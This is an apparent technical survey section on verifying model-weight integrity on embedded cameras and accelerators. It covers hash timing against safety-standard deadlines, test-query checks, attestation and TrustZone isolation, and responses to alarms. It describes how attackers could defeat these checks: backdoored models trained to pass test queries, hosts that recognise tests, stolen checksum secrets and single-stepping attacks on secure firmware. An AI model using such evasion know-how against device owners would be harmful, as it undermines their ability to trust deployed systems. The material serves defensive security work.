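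On the camera, an inference ends 80 ms after its frame arrives. The hash then reads every block in the next three gaps, finishing 297 ms after the frame arrives. If the device holds each answer for 217 ms, it can therefore check every block after the inference that used it and before releasing the answer. With a single hash for the whole model, the wait can be up to 417 ms, because an inference may end just after a pass has begun. The next inference doesn't wait in either case, so the check remains asynchronous. A doorbell can easily send its notification a fifth of a second later. The delay doesn't protect against an attacker who restores the weights before the hash reads them.

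*SILK* applies the same idea within an accelerator. Each group of weights must pass a short check, then wait in a buffer until the next group or groups have also passed, because a change in one group also disrupts the checks after it. The group can then enter the computation, but the results stay on the chip until a longer tag has authenticated the whole segment. If authentication fails, the accelerator discards the results. In simulations of a small language model, SILK increased the time needed to read all the weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design with separate authentication codes. SILK's checking circuit is 28% larger.

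#### Time limits in safety standards

Functional-safety standards limit how late a fault may be detected. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, calls this limit the fault tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, define it as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle's safety mechanism has to detect the fault and react within that time. The definition comes from the standard's vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision.

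Texas Instruments (2023) applies the rule to periodic checks in the safety manual for one of its microcontroller families. The manual lists a regular checksum over static memory among the safety mechanisms, and counts the longest time a mechanism may take to detect a fault. The requirement is

longest detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has a similar limit, the process safety time. Brown (2000) explains in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* that, in a system with no redundancy, diagnostic tests have to find a fault early enough for the system to reach a safe state before the hazard occurs.

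Both limits depend on the hazard. Suppose the camera has to stop a robot arm when somebody approaches. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives 1.6 m per second as the usual assumed walking speed. At that speed, a person first seen one metre from the arm's reach gets there in 0.625 s. If the arm takes 0.2 s to stop, 0.425 s remain for detecting an altered model. Hashing with block references takes at most 0.3 s and meets the limit, but a single hash, at 0.52 s, does not. If the camera sees people from five metres away, 2.9 s remain, and even the queries in a second interpreter would be fast enough. A real safety calculation would need further margins, for instance for the arm's own movement.

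The limit applies to the worst case, so it rules out exponentially distributed intervals, which have no maximum length. Checking blocks in a secret order does have a maximum delay, but at almost 0.6 s it would be too slow for the first example. A designer worried about both faults and attackers may have to hash faster than either concern alone would require.

IEC 61508 also allows some slower checks. According to Analog Devices, a designer may instead run the diagnostic test more than 100 times as often as the safety function has to act. If somebody approaches the arm once an hour, the test must run at least every 36 seconds, which the camera could do by hashing one block per gap. The test interval also matters less if a second, independent channel, such as a laser scanner, can stop the arm.

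Some outputs leave no time for a separate check. In the robot-arm controller that Horvath and colleagues attacked, for example, the model's output moved the arm directly. If a single wrong command can hurt someone, even a one-frame window is too long, so the controller has to check the weights during the inference or hold the command until a check has passed.

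## What each check covers and how an attacker can answer it

A controller that holds every command until its weights have passed a check can still send a wrong command, because the output depends on more than the weights. On the camera, the sensor delivers an image and a preprocessing routine scales the pixel values to the model's input range. The interpreter then runs the model's operations, reading the weights from flash and keeping intermediate results in the arena. The application compares the score for "person" with a threshold and acts on the result.

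If an attacker alters the scaling so that every image reaches the model almost black, the camera will miss people even though the model's weights are intact. An attacker can also flip every answer by changing the one instruction that compares the model's output with the threshold.

The table shows which stages each kind of check covers. The last column is for VECODI, the method by Kiri and colleagues that attaches a proof to every result.

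| Stage | Test queries | In-line check of weights | In-line check of arithmetic | Asynchronous hash | Proof with each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | No | No | No | No | From the sensor's driver onwards |
| Preprocessing | Only if test inputs pass through it | No | No | If the hash includes its code | Yes |
| Inference code | If the change affects a test answer | No | Some errors | If the hash includes it | Yes |
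| Weights | If the change affects a test answer | Those it reads | Only with recorded sums | Those it reads | Against software |
| Working memory | During the test | No | For the operations it covers | No | Against software |
| Output | If the checker reads the final output | No | No | If the hash includes its code | Yes |

An asynchronous hash can't cover working memory because the arena's contents change with every frame, so the owner has no reference value for them.

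### Correct weights, wrong results

*ObfusBFA* (2025), a defence against bit flips, distinguishes attacks on the model from attacks on the code. It describes how flipped bits in a compiled model, or in the mathematical library the model calls, can divert the program so that it performs the wrong computation while the weights stay correct.

Some faults change neither the stored code nor the stored weights. *DeepNcode* (2024) warns that an attacker with physical access to an embedded device can also make the processor skip an instruction. A hash of the code and weights would still match after such a fault. DeepNcode protects 4-bit and 8-bit weights by storing them in a special encoding, and its proven guarantees apply only to the weights.

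An attacker can also target the checking routine. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) points out that a compiler puts a model's built-in checks into the same executable as the model, where an attacker can flip their bits too. In *BitShield*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues propose a defence specifically for compiled models.

The camera can detect lasting changes to its code by including the code in the background hash. In *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025), a proposal for attesting models on microcontrollers, the interpreter takes up 242 KB. Hashing that much code as well would lengthen the camera's pass from 51 to about 75 ms, so the pass would need four gaps between frames instead of three.

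### Correct answers, altered weights

A test query runs the code and the weights together, but correct answers don't show that every weight is unchanged. Five answers from a ten-class model have only 100,000 possible combinations, while the camera's weights consist of 4.2 million bits, so an enormous number of different weight settings must pass the same five tests. Most accidental changes to the weights will fail the tests, but an attacker can train a model to pass them.

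Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining a compressed model on test inputs that an attacker might have collected. After training on 1,000 sensitive samples per class, the model passed more than 80% of the sensitive samples in the test. If the samples are independent, it would pass a check that uses five of them about a third of the time. By comparison, fewer than 2% of PublicCheck's inputs lost their effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in how they generate the inputs, which makes it hard to predict new inputs from collected ones.

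### Covering the path from sensor to output

VECODI covers more of the path because the model's provider puts the sensor driver and the inference code into one program. The Secure World checks the hash of this program and its model when it sets them up, then blocks ordinary software from changing them. For each request, it runs the whole program with interrupts off. It then signs the output together with the code's and model's identities and a counter that prevents reuse of an old proof.

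VECODI adds 0.83 ms to an inference, not counting the signature, which takes another 230 ms on the test board. Kiri and colleagues exclude the signature because the system they compare against also has to sign its results. The camera has only 20 ms to spare per frame, so it couldn't sign every answer. Turning interrupts off for each 80 ms inference would also make the camera's operating system lose about 79 of every 100 one-millisecond clock ticks, unless the designer adds the correction by Joia Neto and colleagues.

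The proof starts at the driver, so it would also accept an image from a substituted camera module. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical faults from their threat model, and the Secure World doesn't hash the model again before each inference. If a bit in a weight flips after set-up, the device would still produce a valid proof, even if the flip made the answer wrong.

### Recognising a test

A query-based check works only if the device treats a test like any other input. A dishonest host that recognises the tests can answer them all correctly by keeping a copy of the approved model for them and using an altered model for everything else.

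Wang and colleagues therefore made PublicCheck's queries resemble ordinary images and tested several ways of telling them apart from real ones. One detector rebuilt each image with an autoencoder and flagged the images that were rebuilt badly. It caught 91.2% of test inputs made by adjusting individual pixels, but less than 2.3% of PublicCheck's inputs at the same threshold. A neural network trained to separate PublicCheck's inputs from ordinary images did no better than guessing.

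When Wang and colleagues set the detector's threshold to catch 90% of PublicCheck's queries, it also flagged about half of the ordinary images. Random guessing would flag 90% of both, so the detector can partly distinguish the queries, although Wang and colleagues take the result as confirmation that nobody can. If the detector's successes are independent, a host could recognise all five queries in a check 59% of the time.

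The false positives would deter some hosts. A provider who runs a compressed model to save money would have to answer half of all ordinary requests with the full model and also pay for the detector. An attacker with a backdoor avoids this problem by using the altered model only for inputs that contain the trigger. That attacker only needs to recognise the trigger, so it doesn't matter how closely the tests resemble ordinary requests.

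Malware on an embedded device may be able to recognise test inputs without examining the image, because ordinary frames come from the sensor and test inputs usually come from flash or a serial port. Michscan is even easier to recognise because it always uses the same input. The owner could display test images in front of the camera's lens, but sensor noise would then alter them slightly each time, so inputs near the decision boundary would no longer have one correct answer.

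A hash can help here because the device has to store both versions of the model. A second full model would take up another 512 KB, and even a short list of altered weights would take a few bytes. If the owner fills the unused flash with known values and hashes all of it, either addition will change the hash. PublicCheck's users can't add this check because they can't read the provider's memory.

### Learning a checksum's secret

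A checksum that relies on a secret is much less effective once an attacker learns the secret. An attacker who knows HASHTAG's table and secret order can change one weight, then calculate a value for another weight that restores the hash. This raises the chance of escaping detection from 1 in 256 to near certainty. RADAR's mask and interleaving must also be kept secret.

Both methods keep their secrets in on-chip SRAM, which Rowhammer attacks on DRAM can't reach. Javaheripi and Koushanfar add that HASHTAG's secrets would be hard to hit even in DRAM because they take up less than 5 KB. That argument addresses overwriting, but an attacker who can read the secrets can also defeat the check. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't corrupt the operating system's kernel.

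On a cheap microcontroller, on-chip memory gives little protection against malware. Porsia and colleagues copied a chip's data memory with an attack that would have exposed a checksum's secret too. An owner should give each device its own secret, so that opening one camera doesn't expose the others' secrets.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar let the user change the order at any time, and each change makes a previously stolen secret useless. The user has to calculate the new reference values from the approved model. If the device calculates them from its current weights, any alteration already present becomes part of the reference. SHA-256 avoids these problems because its security doesn't depend on a secret, but a device that reports to an outside verifier still needs a key to authenticate its reports.

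### Controlling the checker

An intruder who controls the checking software can make it report success without calculating the hash. The check therefore has to run where the intruder can't change it.

An ordinary real-time operating system may not provide such a place. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon explain that in standard FreeRTOS, which they describe as the most common real-time operating system in commercial devices, all tasks run with the same privileges, so any task can read the attestation key and the secret block order. Zephyr and another version of FreeRTOS can restrict each task's memory, but this protection fails if an attacker compromises the kernel. Both have had vulnerabilities that could allow this, including one in FreeRTOS that let an attacker run code remotely.

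This is why SMARM+ and VECODI put their keys and checking code in TrustZone-M's Secure World. Less code there leaves less room for mistakes. VECODI needs 1,523 lines of protected code, but would need 34,865 if the inference library ran there too.

### Attesting the device and the model together

*Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* combines isolation with a standard format for reporting a model's identity. When a cloud service asks whether it can trust a device, the device returns two signed messages, called tokens:

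- The device token identifies the chip and its firmware. The chip maker's security software creates it and signs it with a key unique to the chip.
- The model token contains the model's hash, version and source, and optionally its architecture. It carries a signature made with the device maker's key or another party's.

The model token includes a hash of the device token, so nobody can combine a model token from one device with a device token from another. It also includes the verifier's challenge, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer. Because the tokens are separate, a developer can change the model token's format without modifying the chip maker's software.

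Before creating a token, the device checks the requester by sending it an encrypted random number. The requester has to return a value that depends on both this number and the approved model's hash. The proposal also suggests limiting the number of requests so that an attacker can't keep the device busy with attestation.

#### What the timings include

The prototype runs on an STM32H573, a Cortex-M33 microcontroller at 250 MHz. In its shortest form, creating both tokens takes 27.8 ms, including 15.2 ms for the device token and 1.8 ms for the link between them. The two tokens total 1,084 bytes. If the camera took as long and couldn't interrupt the process, it would miss one frame per attestation.

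Including the architecture makes the model token much larger. For an eight-layer sound-monitoring model, it grows to 9,468 bytes with text labels or 4,218 bytes with numeric ones. Attestation can then take up to six times as long as an inference, which the paper assumes takes 15 to 20 ms.

The 27.8 ms figure is less useful for integrity checking than it appears, because it relies on a model hash that the owner stored when setting up the device. The paper allows this if the weights don't change at run time. But an integrity check is meant to detect unexpected changes, and the stored hash stays the same however much the model changes. Secure boot checks the firmware image, including the model, when the device starts, and the stored hash adds no evidence about later changes.

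The device can instead compute a fresh hash for every request. In the prototype, the model passes in 12 KB pieces through a buffer shared by the ordinary application and the chip maker's security software. If the ordinary application fills this buffer, as the description suggests, malware could supply pieces of an approved copy while a different model runs. The check would be safer if the security software read the model directly from flash. Even then, the tokens would show only which model is installed, not whether it produced a particular answer, because inference runs outside the protected environment.

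### How far to rely on isolation

*M-Step* (Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to treat the Secure World as impenetrable. The researchers use timer interrupts to run protected code on TrustZone-M one instruction at a time, which lets them observe it closely. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used encryption library and recovered complete RSA keys from a single run.

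An attacker with a device's signing key can sign the approved hash whatever model is running, so the quality of the measurement no longer matters. The joint attestation prototype uses elliptic-curve signatures instead of RSA, so the result against RSA doesn't break it directly. A designer could also turn interrupts off while the key is in use, which should prevent single-stepping. On the board Kiri and colleagues used, doing so would block everything else for the 230 ms it takes to sign.

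*SoK* (2024), a survey of security on Cortex-M chips, describes other ways around TrustZone-M, including precisely timed voltage faults that expose protected memory. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, like Kiri and colleagues, exclude physical attacks and side channels. They also cite evidence that configuration mistakes and weak key storage have led to practical attacks on TrustZone-M devices.

Root-of-trust firmware, the code at the base of a chip's security, can contain errors. *Mjolnir* (2026) lists five published vulnerabilities and 22 other security bugs found in such firmware. One vulnerability in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, left a gap between check and use that could let an attacker bypass secure boot.

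Isolation still makes an attack considerably harder, since malware on standard FreeRTOS can read a key directly from memory. But the 2026 findings mean owners need a way to update the protected code and replace its keys. They also make an outside check, such as a separate chip that reads the flash, more valuable on devices where a forged answer could cause serious harm.

### When a check raises an alarm

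An alarm rarely identifies its cause. A hash mismatch shows that the bytes differ from the reference, but the reason could be an attack, a worn memory cell or an update whose new hash nobody recorded. A power-based alarm is less specific, because a failing component can also set it off. Paul and Zuzak argue that any such deviation in a critical device should be investigated, and they let the owner adjust the threshold.

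With many devices, false alarms can outnumber real ones even at a strict threshold. In a fleet of 10,000, Michscan's looser threshold causes about 880 false alarms a year. If somebody tampers with ten of the devices that year, only about one alarm in 90 is real. Repeating the test would eliminate most alarms caused by random noise, but a failing component would keep triggering them. An owner who can read the weights should hash them before concluding that the model has changed.

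Automatic shutdown also lets an attacker disable the camera by flipping a single bit. Abumandour and colleagues found that a random flip in an 8-bit weight tensor usually doesn't affect accuracy at all, but it would still shut down a camera that halts whenever a hash fails. An attacker could do this without the skill to plant a backdoor, and a bit flip in an ageing memory cell could cause the same shutdown.

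Li and colleagues list several alternatives to continuing with damaged weights. The device can halt, wait for a clean copy, hand over to a second system or set the affected weights to zero. The table compares these options for the camera, using the nRF52840's write speed for reloading.

| Response | Effect on the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | No service until somebody intervenes | Provoking one alarm is enough to stop the device |
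| Reload one 4 KB block | Pause of 42 ms, plus erasing | The alteration may return |
| Reload the whole model | Pause of over 5 s, plus erasing | The alteration may return |
| Set affected weights to zero | Continues with lower accuracy | Missed alterations remain |
| Use a backup model or fixed rule | Continues with fewer functions | The backup needs storage and its own check |

Setting weights to zero works best when there is little damage. With groups of 128 weights, RADAR raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 5.66% to 67.51% after five bit flips. The recovered accuracy was about one percentage point lower after ten. That may be good enough for counting visitors until the device can reload the model, but the application should mark the results as less reliable.

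Reloading restores full accuracy, but it doesn't remove any malware that caused the change. Unlimited reloading can also damage the device. If a block keeps failing and the camera rewrites it after every 0.3 s pass, the block reaches 10,000 write cycles in 50 minutes. The camera should count its repairs and stop rewriting a block that fails repeatedly.

A sensible first step is to reread the suspect block, which takes 0.4 ms. If the second reading matches the reference, the camera can continue, but it should record the event because transient tampering would give the same result. If the mismatch remains, the camera can switch to a backup while it reloads the block. After several failures, it should request service. Malware may suppress that request, so the owner must also treat a missing report as an alarm, although network failures will then cause false alarms.

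The right backup depends on the camera's job. If it guards a robot arm, it can report a person in every frame, which safely stops the arm but interrupts production. If it unlocks a door, it can stop recognising faces and require a key. A doorbell can keep ringing without identifying anyone. Halting a device such as a syringe pump would be dangerous if the patient depends on continuous treatment, so the pump needs a simple dosing rule that works without the model.
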